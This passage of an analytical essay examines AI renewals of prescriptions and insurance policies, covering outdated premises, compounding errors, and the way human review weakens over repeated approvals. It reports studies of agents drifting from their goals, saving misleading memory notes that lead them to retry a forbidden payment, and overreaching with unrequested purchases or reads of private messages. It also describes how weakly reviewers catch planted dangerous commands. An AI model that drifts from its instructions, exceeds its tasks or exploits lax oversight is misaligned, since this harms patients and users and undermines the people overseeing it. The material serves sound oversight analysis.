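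The 10% is a rough benchmark, and the reviewers acknowledged that the evidence was limited. It also includes drugs that were a poor choice from the start. But two of the four forms of overprescribing they describe closely fit the problem of outdated reasons. In one, a patient's condition changes and nobody reviews the prescription. For example, a diabetes drug that suited someone in their 60s may not suit them in their 90s. In the other, a patient no longer needs a drug but keeps getting it.

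### What to compare the AI with

This evidence supports the Utah office's claim that human renewals are often poorly informed, so critics can't assume that a patient who doesn't use the AI will get a careful reassessment. But if human prescribers already leave large numbers of people on drugs too long, doing no worse than they do is a low standard. An AI could meet that standard and still increase the total harm, since quicker and easier renewals could keep more people on drugs that they should stop.

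Professional standards are higher than this. In the UK, the General Medical Council's *Good practice in proposing, prescribing, providing and managing medicines and devices* requires doctors to make sure every repeat prescription they sign is safe and appropriate. They should also agree a review date with the patient and explain what to do if side effects appear. But doctors have had little national guidance on repeat prescribing. After the 2021 review, two professional bodies developed a toolkit that the Royal College of General Practitioners' *Repeat prescribing* describes as the first national good practice guidance on the subject in 20 years.

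The evidence also suggests that access to records isn't enough. Many of these prescribers had at least some of the patient's records and still let treatment run on, perhaps because nothing prompted them to consider stopping. An AI could do better than people by checking at every renewal, however busy the clinic was, how long the treatment was meant to last. But it could do this only if somebody had recorded the intended duration.

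A fair test would compare the AI's renewals with an ordinary clinic's renewals for similar patients. Independent clinicians would examine each patient's full record and count the renewals made for reasons that no longer held. They would also need to count patients who went without a drug they still needed, because otherwise a clinic could score well just by refusing renewals.

Option B would make part of this easier to measure. When a patient agrees to share her record, the AI could first decide using only Surescripts and the interview, then read the record and decide again. The share of decisions that changed would show how much the record matters. This wouldn't settle the question for patients who refuse access, since they may differ in important ways, but it would be better evidence than an argument about what other clinics do.

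### Recording what a decision depends on

The most direct remedy is to store the premises with the decision. Someone then has to reconsider the decision if any of its premises change, but not if something else does.

A change undermines an earlier decision if the decision depended on the thing that changed, however large or small the change is. Muro's *After ‘Allow’* gives the example of an AI agent that prepares a $42,000 payment to a supplier. The payment passes every check, but the company places the supplier under fraud review before the money goes out. The review should stop the payment, even though it changes only one entry in a database. The approval would still have held if the supplier had moved its headquarters, replaced its chief executive and redesigned its website.

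Muro suggests that designers settle four questions in advance: which facts supported the approval, which must remain true until the action takes effect, which changes require a new look, and what happens if a required fact turns out to be false or the system can't check it. For the woman taking lisinopril, a doctor might record the following:

| Premise | Where the system looks | If it no longer holds | If the system can't tell |
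|---|---|---|---|
| She isn't pregnant | Her answer at each renewal | Don't renew, and arrange urgent contact with a doctor | Ask her to take a test before renewing |
| Her kidneys are healthy | A blood test from the past year | Escalate to a doctor | Renew for 30 days while she gets a test |
| No doctor has stopped the drug | Notes from recent visits | Don't renew, and confirm with her doctor | Ask her clinic |

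If a blood test shows kidney damage, the system can send the patient's case to a doctor that day, without waiting for the next renewal, but a new phone number doesn't trigger a review. If the system checked only at renewals, a change that undermined the original decision at a random time during a 90-day supply would go undetected for an average of 45 days.

The last column matters because an unknown fact is different from a false one. If software treats every missing blood test as a failure, patients could lose drugs they need, but if it treats every missing test as a pass, it again assumes that nothing has changed.

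The Doctronic pilot's contract already works partly this way. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) lets the office require the parties to amend the agreement if a change in the law affects whether any provision is enforceable. If they can't agree on a new one, the agreement ends as of the day the new law took effect. The parties identified a premise, the current law, and decided what should happen if it changed. They could also backdate the end of the agreement, whereas a doctor can't retroactively stop a prescription for tablets the patient has already taken.

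England's review recommended that professional standards emphasize routinely recording the reason for each prescription, and that computer systems make this easy. A note such as "omeprazole while taking naproxen" would take a few seconds to write, and software could then flag the omeprazole when the naproxen stops.

### Where recorded premises fail

As with the conditions on a standing permission, the premises people take for granted are the easiest to leave out, because there seems to be no reason to mention them. For example, a doctor may assume, without recording it, that a patient's husband will keep helping her with her pills, and nobody will think to update the prescription when he dies. Reviewing past mistakes can reveal some of these premises, and each can become a new question for later patients, but a review won't reveal a premise that has never caused a visible problem.

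A recorded premise can also stop being true without producing any data. The system can detect kidney damage only through a blood test, so if nobody orders one, the last recorded result will continue to look fine. The record therefore needs to state how old each piece of evidence can be. Even when a result is within that limit, the patient's kidneys may have worsened since the test.

Some decisions depend on something not existing yet. A doctor may choose a drug because no better one is available, and that reason no longer holds once a better one arrives. The Utah Medical Licensing Board was worried about this when it warned of patients remaining on outdated therapy. Nothing in the patient's own life would trigger a review, so someone has to watch for new treatments and guidelines and identify the patients each one affects. Software can identify them well if the reasons are on file, since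 one update could flag every patient whose doctor chose the older drug for lack of an alternative.

Recording more premises also creates more work for clinicians. In the model with five premises, about 14% of patients would have at least one premise fail each quarter, so clinicians would need to reconsider about 141 of every 1,000 cases, even if the checks never raised a false alarm. Adding minor premises increases the number of alerts without making patients much safer, so a premise is worth recording only if its failure could change the decision.

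Finally, a premise may weaken gradually. A patient's kidney function might fall by 4% from each test to the next. If the software sends her to a doctor only when a result is at least 10% worse than the previous one, it will never send her, even after her kidney function has fallen by about a third over 10 tests. If it compared each result with the one on file when the doctor made the original decision, it would trigger a review at the third test.

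## How small errors add up across renewals

Software that compares each kidney test only with the previous one can miss a steady decline, and it can miss a steady change in the terms of a decision in the same way. Suppose the homeowner's policy costs $1,000 in the first year, and the assistant may accept changes of up to 5%. With a fixed comparison, the software measures every renewal against the original decision. With a rolling comparison, it measures each renewal against the one before. If p_n is the premium after n renewals, the limits are:

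- Fixed: p_n ≤ 1.05 × p_0
- Rolling: p_n ≤ 1.05 × p_{n−1}, which allows p_n to reach 1.05^n × p_0

| Renewals | Highest premium, fixed comparison | Highest premium, rolling comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,050 | $1,050 |
| 4 | $1,050 | $1,216 |
| 12 | $1,050 | $1,796 |
| 24 | $1,050 | $3,225 |

With a rolling comparison, the homeowner could be paying 80% more after 12 renewals, even though every renewal passed the check. If the insurer instead cut the flood cover by 5% a year, 46% of it would be gone.

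These are the largest changes the limits allow. If the premium were equally likely to rise or fall by 5% each year, many changes would cancel out, and the typical difference after 12 renewals would be about 17%. A rolling comparison is most dangerous when something pushes every change in the same direction, such as an insurer's interest in higher premiums.

A fixed comparison sends more cases to people. If premiums rise by 3% a year with inflation, the second renewal is 6.1% above the original, and the assistant has to escalate. The homeowner could tie the limit to a published index of building costs, so that it follows general prices instead of the insurer's own, or could approve the new premium as the new baseline. The assistant shouldn't be able to reset the baseline itself, because resetting it after every renewal would turn the fixed comparison into a rolling one.

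Even a fixed comparison allows some drift if it checks each term separately. A premium 5% higher and cover 5% lower are each within the limit, but together they give the homeowner about 10% less cover per dollar.

Many AI agents handle their own instructions in a way that resembles a rolling comparison. When a long task fills the space a model has for text, the agent summarizes the work so far and continues from the summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code build each later summary on the previous one, so information can only be lost. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that summaries in real coding sessions dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. Benchmark scores barely changed for models that can hold a million tokens (pieces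 of words), so ordinary tests could easily miss the loss.

Across renewals, an insurance assistant is therefore likely to retain the instruction "keep my home insured" but more likely to lose "never switch insurers". A custodian that keeps the original decision outside the model prevents this loss.

### Mistakes in copying human choices

In imitation learning, engineers train a system to copy choices that people made in recorded examples. A renewal AI trained on doctors' past decisions would learn this way. Its examples come from situations that doctors' decisions led to. If the AI makes a mistake, the patient may end up in a situation that no example covers, where the AI is more likely to make another mistake.

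Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that a system's expected number of mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps in its task. Suppose the system has a probability ε of making a mistake at each step while it stays in familiar situations, and the task takes T steps. If it always recovered immediately, it would make about Tε mistakes. But a mistake at the first step can spoil all the steps that follow, and a mistake at the second can spoil nearly as many, so the expected number can rise to an upper limit of T²ε.

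With an error rate (ε) of 0.01 and 12 renewals (T), Tε is 0.12 and T²ε is 1.44. The larger figure is an upper limit. If the first mistake in a chain made every later renewal wrong too, there would be about 0.75 bad renewals per chain on average, or 750 for 1,000 patients, compared with 120 if each mistake affected only one renewal. Doubling the length of the chains to 24 renewals would raise the 120 to 240 and the 750 to about 2,800.

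Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, reduced this to linear growth for many tasks by asking the human again. In their method, DAgger, engineers train a system on the human's examples and then let it act. The human looks at the situations it got into and says what they would have done in each. The engineers add these answers to the examples, retrain the system and repeat. After enough rounds, the examples also cover the system's own mistakes and how to recover from them.

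The bound on the extra loss is then roughly uTε, where u is the most that one mistake can add if the human takes over right afterwards. u is small if a doctor can easily correct the mistake, but it can be large if the mistake causes permanent kidney damage. When u is as large as T, asking the human again doesn't improve the bound.

To apply this to renewals, doctors would need to see patients after a year of AI renewals and decide what to prescribe. Reviewing the first renewals after a launch can't replace this, because humans managed those patients' treatment until then.

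### Later results on compounding errors

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that no method can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case, even one that can keep asking the human. The linear result therefore depends on mistakes being recoverable.

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent result in which errors do not compound in a system that learns only from records. This requires a suitable training objective, error-free examples and a system capable of representing how the human decides.

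Sriraman and colleagues then examined learning from examples that contain random mistakes. To match what the human would have done without those mistakes, a system that learns only from records needs exponentially more examples as tasks get longer. If 10% of the recorded choices are noise, moving from 12 steps to 40 multiplies the number of examples needed by about 19. The number grows much more slowly when the system can query the human again, even if the human still makes the same mistakes. This matters for prescribing because the records include many drugs that doctors continued for too long.

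The other requirement may be harder to meet. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studied how errors grow when the type of model doesn't fit the behavior it is learning. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) concluded from simulated movement tasks that this mismatch may be a more fundamental cause of compounding errors than a shortage of examples. Sriraman and colleagues note that a mismatch can arise when the human sees more than the system does. A doctor who has the patient's chart may stop a drug for reasons that an AI with only a pharmacy fill record can't see, and more examples won't reveal them.

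How errors add up also depends on the kind of choice the AI makes. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, studied systems that choose from a continuous range, as a robot does when it sets the force of a movement. They proved that errors can grow exponentially even if the surroundings settle after a disturbance, although more complex policies or sufficiently varied examples can prevent this. This is an argument for continuation-only authority, because an AI that can only renew, escalate or let a decision lapse has a few distinct options, while one that adjusted doses would be choosing from something closer to a continuous range.

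Asking again has also helped language models in practice. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained two small student models to fix software bugs, with a larger model as the teacher. The teacher sometimes took over during the task and labeled every situation the student reached. The students solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the problems in a standard test, 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than with the best alternative training method.

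Renewals most resemble the quadratic case when each of the system's outputs becomes its next input. This partly happens with Doctronic's AI when a returning patient photographs the label from the AI's previous renewal. If the software loaded the original prescription instead, copying mistakes would add up roughly linearly, but earlier renewals would still have affected the patient's body. The quadratic bound applies to systems that learn by copying people, so it can't be used to estimate how errors grow in an AI that applies written guidelines.

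### When "stable for two years" means nobody looked

For a patient on 90-day supplies, two stable years means about eight renewals. How much they show depends on whether anyone would have noticed a problem. Suppose there was a 10% chance at the start that a drug was slowly harming the patient, and that none of the eight renewals revealed any harm. If the checks are independent, the chance of harm is now:

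| Chance that each renewal would reveal the harm | Chance of harm after eight renewals with no sign of it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04% |
| 5% | 7% |
| 0% | 10% |

If the checks can't detect the harm, eight renewals are no evidence of safety. But in all three cases, the dispensing record shows eight supplies of the same drug at the same dose.

The remedy is to record what was measured at each renewal. "Blood pressure 128 over 80 on June 3" is evidence that the treatment is working, while "patient reports no changes" is weaker. A pharmacy record shows only that the patient collected the tablets.

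Other people may also rely on these renewals. A new doctor could find eight supplies of a drug in the patient's Surescripts history and assume that a colleague had judged it appropriate each time. If the doctor renews the prescription on that assumption, the record will contain a human approval based on the AI's earlier ones.

AI agents that save notes on past tasks can mislead themselves in a similar way. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) calls this the self-confirmation trap. In its example, a customer can't use travel certificates to pay for reservation changes. An agent tries to pay with one anyway, and the system rejects the payment. The agent wrongly blames the order of its steps and saves a note advising itself to reorder them and try the forbidden payment again.

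*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) tested agents that look up records of their own earlier runs. After the researchers added errors to a driving agent's starting memory, its performance fell rapidly within 500 runs, even when it saved nothing new. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how an error in a saved lesson shapes the agent's next attempts. The agent then writes the error into a new lesson, so deleting the original lesson would no longer remove it.

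Luck can have the same effect, as *Lessons from Luck* (2026) discusses. If an insurance assistant skips a check and nothing goes wrong, it might record that the check is unnecessary. It would then skip it at every renewal, including one where the check mattered.

### Training on past approvals

A developer could also retrain the AI on its own past decisions. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) tested this with an image classifier that was biased toward the label "dog". Over 90 rounds, the training set grew from 50,000 images to 500,000, and the classifier labeled either 50% or 80% of the new ones. The bias grew in both cases, and faster when the classifier supplied more of the labels. Overall accuracy still rose, by 2.4% and 1.6%, because the classifier had more data to learn from.

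A renewal AI retrained on its own approvals could agree with physicians more often overall while getting worse for one group, such as older patients who take many drugs. A developer would have to measure each group separately to find the problem.

Doctronic's plan is safer than this because it relies on physicians' opinions. After physicians judged 31% of escalations overcautious, co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medications. If the AI had approved all those cases, its approval rate would have been about 81% instead of 72%.

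Physicians can point out an unnecessary escalation immediately, but if they also miss an unsafe renewal, nobody corrects it until the patient becomes ill, and perhaps not even then. Repeated tuning could therefore make the AI too ready to renew. To guard against this, the company could keep a fixed set of difficult cases, have independent doctors decide them from scratch, and test every new version on them.

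### Goal drift in AI agents

Several experiments have measured whether language-model agents keep to their instructions over long tasks. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund. In the tests most relevant to renewals, each agent first had to maximize profit for up to 64 quarters, then minimize carbon emissions for 10 more. The instructions explicitly told it to sell its high-emission stocks in the second phase. The researchers gave each agent two drift scores from 0 to 1, one for buying the wrong stocks and one for failing to sell those it already held.

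GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, and in the hardest conditions it kept only a few that it should have sold. Across the models, drift was consistently larger through inaction (keeping the wrong stocks) than through action (buying them). In one version of the test, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost none of the wrong stocks but kept more of them as the first phase got longer.

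Text length was probably not the main cause of the drift, because most of the drift disappeared when the researchers replaced the first phase with one long message of repeated text. When they replaced the agent's own earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their past behavior, although most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

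*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. The agents had to maximize profit for 30 steps while messages pressed them to care about emissions instead. Apart from GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, the models showed almost no drift. The researchers then gave the newer models the history of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had them continue it for 10 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal.

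In another test, GPT-4o mini managed the fund first, and newer models then took over and had to pursue profit. Most put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the low-emission stocks they had inherited. When the first phase lasted 32 steps, the longest tested, only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within 10 steps. A smaller experiment with agents ranking patients in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect of inherited history depends heavily on the setting.

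The 30-step test is a weak guide to renewals, because an insurance assistant can start each year with a new session and a clean copy of its instructions. The inherited histories are more relevant because, when a company replaces its model, the new one may read years of its predecessor's renewals and treat them as the normal way to decide. The unsold stocks are the closest parallel, since the agents made new choices correctly but continued old ones they should have ended. But these tests were small and used models from 2024 and 2025. The newer models did better, which suggests that current ones would drift less.

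Drift doesn't have to grow forever either. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that in conversations with many turns, drift settled at a limited level, and that reminding the model of its goal lowered that level. A simple formula shows how this can happen:

D_{n+1} = (1 − c) × D_n + a

Here D_n is the drift after n cycles, a is the new drift in each cycle, and c is the share of existing drift that gets corrected. If each cycle adds two percentage points and corrects 20% of existing drift, drift levels off at a/c, or 10 points. Without correction, it reaches 24 points after 12 cycles and keeps rising. A rolling comparison corrects none of the earlier drift, because it measures each renewal against the last one, as if that one were correct. A reminder of the original decision increases c.

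### Documents that pass through a model repeatedly

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) describes an experiment that closely resembles a renewal chain. The researchers gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields and asked them to make a change, then reverse it. For example, a model split a charity's accounts into one file per type of expense, then merged them back in date order. A perfect model would recover the original document. The researchers repeated this with different edits until each document had gone through 20 interactions. Each edit started from the model's last output, but the researchers scored the result against the original.

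| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 | Runs with at least one large failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 72% |

The average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. Scores on short tests were poor predictors of scores on long ones. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two interactions but were 16 points apart after 20. In a longer test, GPT 5.4's score fell below 60 after 100 interactions. A basic set of tools for running code and editing files didn't help, and lowered GPT 5.4's score after 20 interactions to 68.3.

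The losses were smaller than simple compounding would produce. If GPT 5.4 had kept losing the same share of the document as in its first two interactions, its score after 20 would have been about 56. About 80% of the total loss came from a few large failures, each of which lowered the score by at least 10 points in a single round trip. A rolling comparison could catch these failures because the document changes sharply from one version to the next. A fixed comparison is needed to catch the slower damage that makes up the rest.

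Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking, and points out that commercial systems can add verification and specialized tools. Models are also improving quickly. After 20 interactions, the November 2024 version of GPT 4o scored 14.7, while the March 2026 model GPT 5.4 scored 71.5.

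Ordinary software can copy a prescription's drug, dose and instructions exactly at every renewal. But errors can build up if a model writes a new summary of the patient's history each time and bases each summary on the last. "Stop if her potassium rises" could become "monitor potassium" and later disappear. Keeping the original text and letting the model add dated notes would avoid this.

### Combinations that nobody chose

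Renewing all of a patient's drugs, like letting one lapse, can leave her on a treatment that no doctor chose. Suppose an arthritis clinic prescribes naproxen for a patient to take when her knee flares up. Her family doctor prescribes lisinopril for high blood pressure, and another doctor later adds chlorthalidone, which makes the body shed salt and water. Both doctors know about the naproxen but assume she takes it only a few days a year. An AI then renews all three drugs for 90 days at a time. With plenty of naproxen at home, she starts taking it daily alongside the other two drugs.

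All three drugs are on Utah's list. Doctors call this kind of combination the "triple whammy" because it can cause sudden kidney injury. Each renewal matches its own prescription in drug, dose and instructions, but nobody decided that she should take all three every day.

This situation could be common, because many patients renew more than one drug. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that "lots of people" come back almost immediately for a second prescription, and sometimes a third. He argues that the system handles this well because it checks for drug interactions "on every renewal".

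Checking at every renewal addresses part of the problem well, because the check uses the patient's current list of drugs and can find a combination that didn't exist when any of the doctors made their original decisions. The AI may also check more often than a busy clinic would. The triple whammy is well known, and a competent check should catch it if the AI learns that she now takes naproxen every day.

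But the AI may not learn this. Americans can buy naproxen without a prescription, and those purchases don't appear in pharmacy dispensing records. The AI asks about other medicines, but a patient may not think of a common painkiller as a medicine. The label and the dispensing record also don't show whether she takes the tablets every day or keeps most of them in a drawer.

Checking drugs in pairs can also miss dangerous combinations, because a group of drugs can be dangerous even if every pair in it is acceptable. Eight drugs form 28 pairs and 56 groups of three. Five drugs might each make an older patient slightly dizzy, for example, and together cause a fall. It is unclear whether Doctronic's check covers such groups, and Pavelle gave no figures for how many problems it has found.

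An interaction check can also find no known conflict even when the treatment as a whole no longer makes sense. Naproxen can raise blood pressure, so the chlorthalidone might be treating a side effect of the painkiller. A doctor who noticed this might stop the naproxen and find that the patient no longer needed the chlorthalidone. The AI can only escalate the case, and it would do so only if the check covered more than dangerous interactions.

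It would help if the system stored the last drug list that a clinician had reviewed as a whole, including how often the patient took each drug, and escalated any renewal where the current combination differed. Before renewing the naproxen, it would check the lisinopril and the chlorthalidone too. Patients with several doctors may not have such a list, because each doctor has reviewed only part of the treatment. In that case, a clinician would have to review all the drugs together before the AI's first renewal.

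## How human review weakens as renewals repeat

A clinician's review of all a patient's drugs before the AI's first renewal protects the patient only while someone keeps checking. Over a long renewal chain, human review can weaken for three reasons. The organization running the system may cut it back to save time. Reviewers may pay less attention after approving hundreds of similar cases. And the people who know the reasons for the original decision may leave, or lose the skill to make it again. Hiring more reviewers would make up for a planned cut, but it wouldn't make each reviewer more attentive or restore the knowledge of why a doctor chose a drug five years ago.

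### What a 5% sample catches

Utah plans to move from having physicians review every renewal to reviewing a monthly sample of 5–10%. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 renewals a month and 1% of them, or 100, are wrong. If reviewers check a random 5% of renewals, they will see about five of the wrong ones. Reviewers who notice 60% of errors will catch about three, and the other 97 or so will go uncorrected.

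Each time a patient renews, reviewers get another chance to find the same mistake. But there is only a 3% chance that they sample a given renewal and catch the mistake, so after eight renewals, or about two years, the chance that they have found it is 22%. Finding it would take 33 renewals on average, or more than eight years. For about two-thirds of patients, no human would look at any of the eight renewals.

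Sampling is better for measuring the AI's performance than for protecting individual patients. If the errors have a common cause, such as a safety warning the AI doesn't know about, three examples may be enough to find and fix all 100. If they depend on each patient's circumstances, finding three helps only those three patients. A small sample is also slow to reveal change. If the error rate doubled to 2%, reviewers would find an average of six errors a month instead of three, but in any given month they would still have about a 15% chance of finding three or fewer.

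Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that policymakers often add a person to an automated process without working out how the person and the machine will perform together. They list several jobs for that person, including correcting errors, being accountable and slowing the process down. Reviewing a monthly sample can help a regulator hold a company accountable for its overall error rate, but it corrects very few errors. A rule meant to protect patients would need to state what share of bad renewals reviewers must catch, as well as how many renewals they must see.

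### What 250 patients without harm can show

The argument for reducing review is usually that nothing has gone wrong so far. Statisticians can judge such evidence with the rule of three. If the rate of serious harm is p and patients are independent, the chance of seeing no serious harm among n patients is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives a p of about 3/n, the highest rate reasonably compatible with seeing no serious harm.

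For 250 patients, the limit is 3/250, or 1.2%. For 1,250 patients, the number in the first two phases of Utah's signed agreement, it is 0.24%. If 10,000 people then used the service, those rates would mean 120 and 24 serious harms, respectively. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but finding no harm in groups this small can't establish that.

These limits apply only if somebody follows every patient long enough to learn the outcome. If the company loses touch with 100 of the 250, the limit rises to 2%. Because a physician approves every renewal in phase one, a clean record there wouldn't show that the AI is safe on its own.

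Neither figure covers harm that appears only after many cycles. Suppose a drug damages some patients' kidneys and the first symptoms appear around the sixth renewal. A study of 1,250 patients who each renewed twice would include 2,500 renewals, but none would be a patient's sixth. To apply the 0.24% limit to two years of treatment, researchers would have to follow 1,250 patients for two years, which is longer than Utah's original 12-month agreement. They would also have to track down patients who stopped using the service, because people who became ill may be the most likely to leave.

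Breast screening provides better evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read in the standard way or with AI support. AI support cut the reading workload by 44%, and detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. The researchers then counted the cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, where harm from weaker review would show up, and found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. So an organization can sometimes reduce human work safely, but in this case finding that out took a very large trial and a long wait.

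### Reviewers who expect to approve

The assumption that reviewers notice 60% of errors may be generous, because a renewal queue combines several conditions that make errors hard to notice.

One reason review weakens is that the reviewer starts from an existing arrangement. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave students hypothetical choices, such as how to invest an inheritance. Some versions presented the options neutrally, while others described one as the current arrangement, which tended to make it more popular. Extrapolating from their results, they estimated that a candidate who would tie a neutral election would win it by 59% to 41% as the incumbent. A renewal reviewer always knows which option is the current one. Some of this preference is reasonable, since a drug the patient already takes has a track record, but the reviewer may also favor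 a drug they would never have chosen for a new patient.

Another reason review weakens is that errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested the effect of rarity in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), in which volunteers looked for tools in images resembling baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) later found that the effect disappeared in their version of the task when people could correct their last answer, which suggests that many of the misses were hasty responses rather than failures to see. Although reading a patient's file is different from searching an image, a physician working through a queue in which 99 of 100 renewals are fine has a similar reason to answer quickly, and may never reopen a case after approving it.

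The AI's recommendation also influences the reviewer through automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

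A smaller study is more relevant to renewals because it included cases where the AI failed to raise a concern. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. A physician who receives a recommendation to renew similarly learns that the AI found nothing to worry about.

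Both studies used far more AI errors than a working system would make, and no patient depended on the answers, so the percentages don't predict what would happen in a clinic. Training may not fully solve the problem. In a randomized trial of 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, those who received suggestions with errors still reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so training may still have helped somewhat.

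*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. A reviewer can confirm in seconds that a renewal has the right dose, but finding out whether the patient still needs the drug takes a conversation. The reviewer is therefore most likely to rely on the AI when judging whether the drug is still needed.

### People who ask to be asked

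Users can also review their own AI assistants. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the tasks it had been given.

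One group had to approve or deny every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight actions and referred the other 10 to participants, including all seven that went too far. The third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approved every action | AI model screened first | Wrote their own rules |
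|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Excessive actions blocked overall | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Their "ask" rules sent 199 excessive actions back to them, and they approved 133. In 56 of the 199 cases, the person had said before the task that the assistant should never do that, but they approved 24 of the 56 anyway.

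Fatigue is a poor explanation for the gap in approvals, because the rule writers saw fewer prompts than the people who had to approve everything. Part of the gap arose because ten of the 35 rule writers chose "never" for private information, so only the more permissive ones got prompts about it. But the rule writers also blocked fewer excessive actions overall, even counting everything their "never" rules stopped. Perhaps writing rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Yan didn't ask for their reasons, and notes that participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

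The study took about 11 minutes and used no real money or messages. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference in blocking between the rule writers and the people who approved everything remained statistically reliable. The study still shows a weakness in instructions such as "ask me if the premium rises by more than 5%". The homeowner has postponed the decision about a larger increase, and has little protection if they then approve whatever the assistant proposes.

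### What users of coding agents approve

Coding agents provide the most data on repeated approval, because they may ask permission dozens of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Plans give people more to disagree about, but the difference also suggests that reviewers think harder about a whole proposal than about one small step. A physician might likewise give more thought to a patient's full treatment than to eight separate refills.

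Most commands are safe, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% caught it. The catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with its own automated check, and the testers were not protecting their own work. But planting known errors is a good way to test what reviewers notice, and a company that renews prescriptions could do the same. If its reviewers caught only 13.6% of errors, the monthly sample of 500 renewals would reveal, on average, fewer than one of the 100 bad renewals.

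Many users stop reviewing individual actions. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic study found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users, so some had replaced advance approval with watching and stepping in. That works for a programmer who can see the agent working, but not for a yearly insurance renewal that nobody watches as it happens.

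Some users turn approval off because the prompts are too frequent or tell them too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files (2026)* examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved prompts that didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It? (2026)*, a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work rather than growing trust. A system that treats 20 approvals in a row as evidence that a person wants less review could therefore be wrong, because the person may just be tired.

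The best evidence on how individual reviewers change over time comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. From the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The size of the proposed changes stayed about the same. In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by humans fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June.

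Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, because reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, and all the agents were updated during 2025, so without a measure of code quality the study can't distinguish careless approval from deserved approval. The study does show that the same reviewer can apply a different standard after a few months, so an approval rate from the start of a program may not mean the same thing a year later.

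### Losing the people who know why

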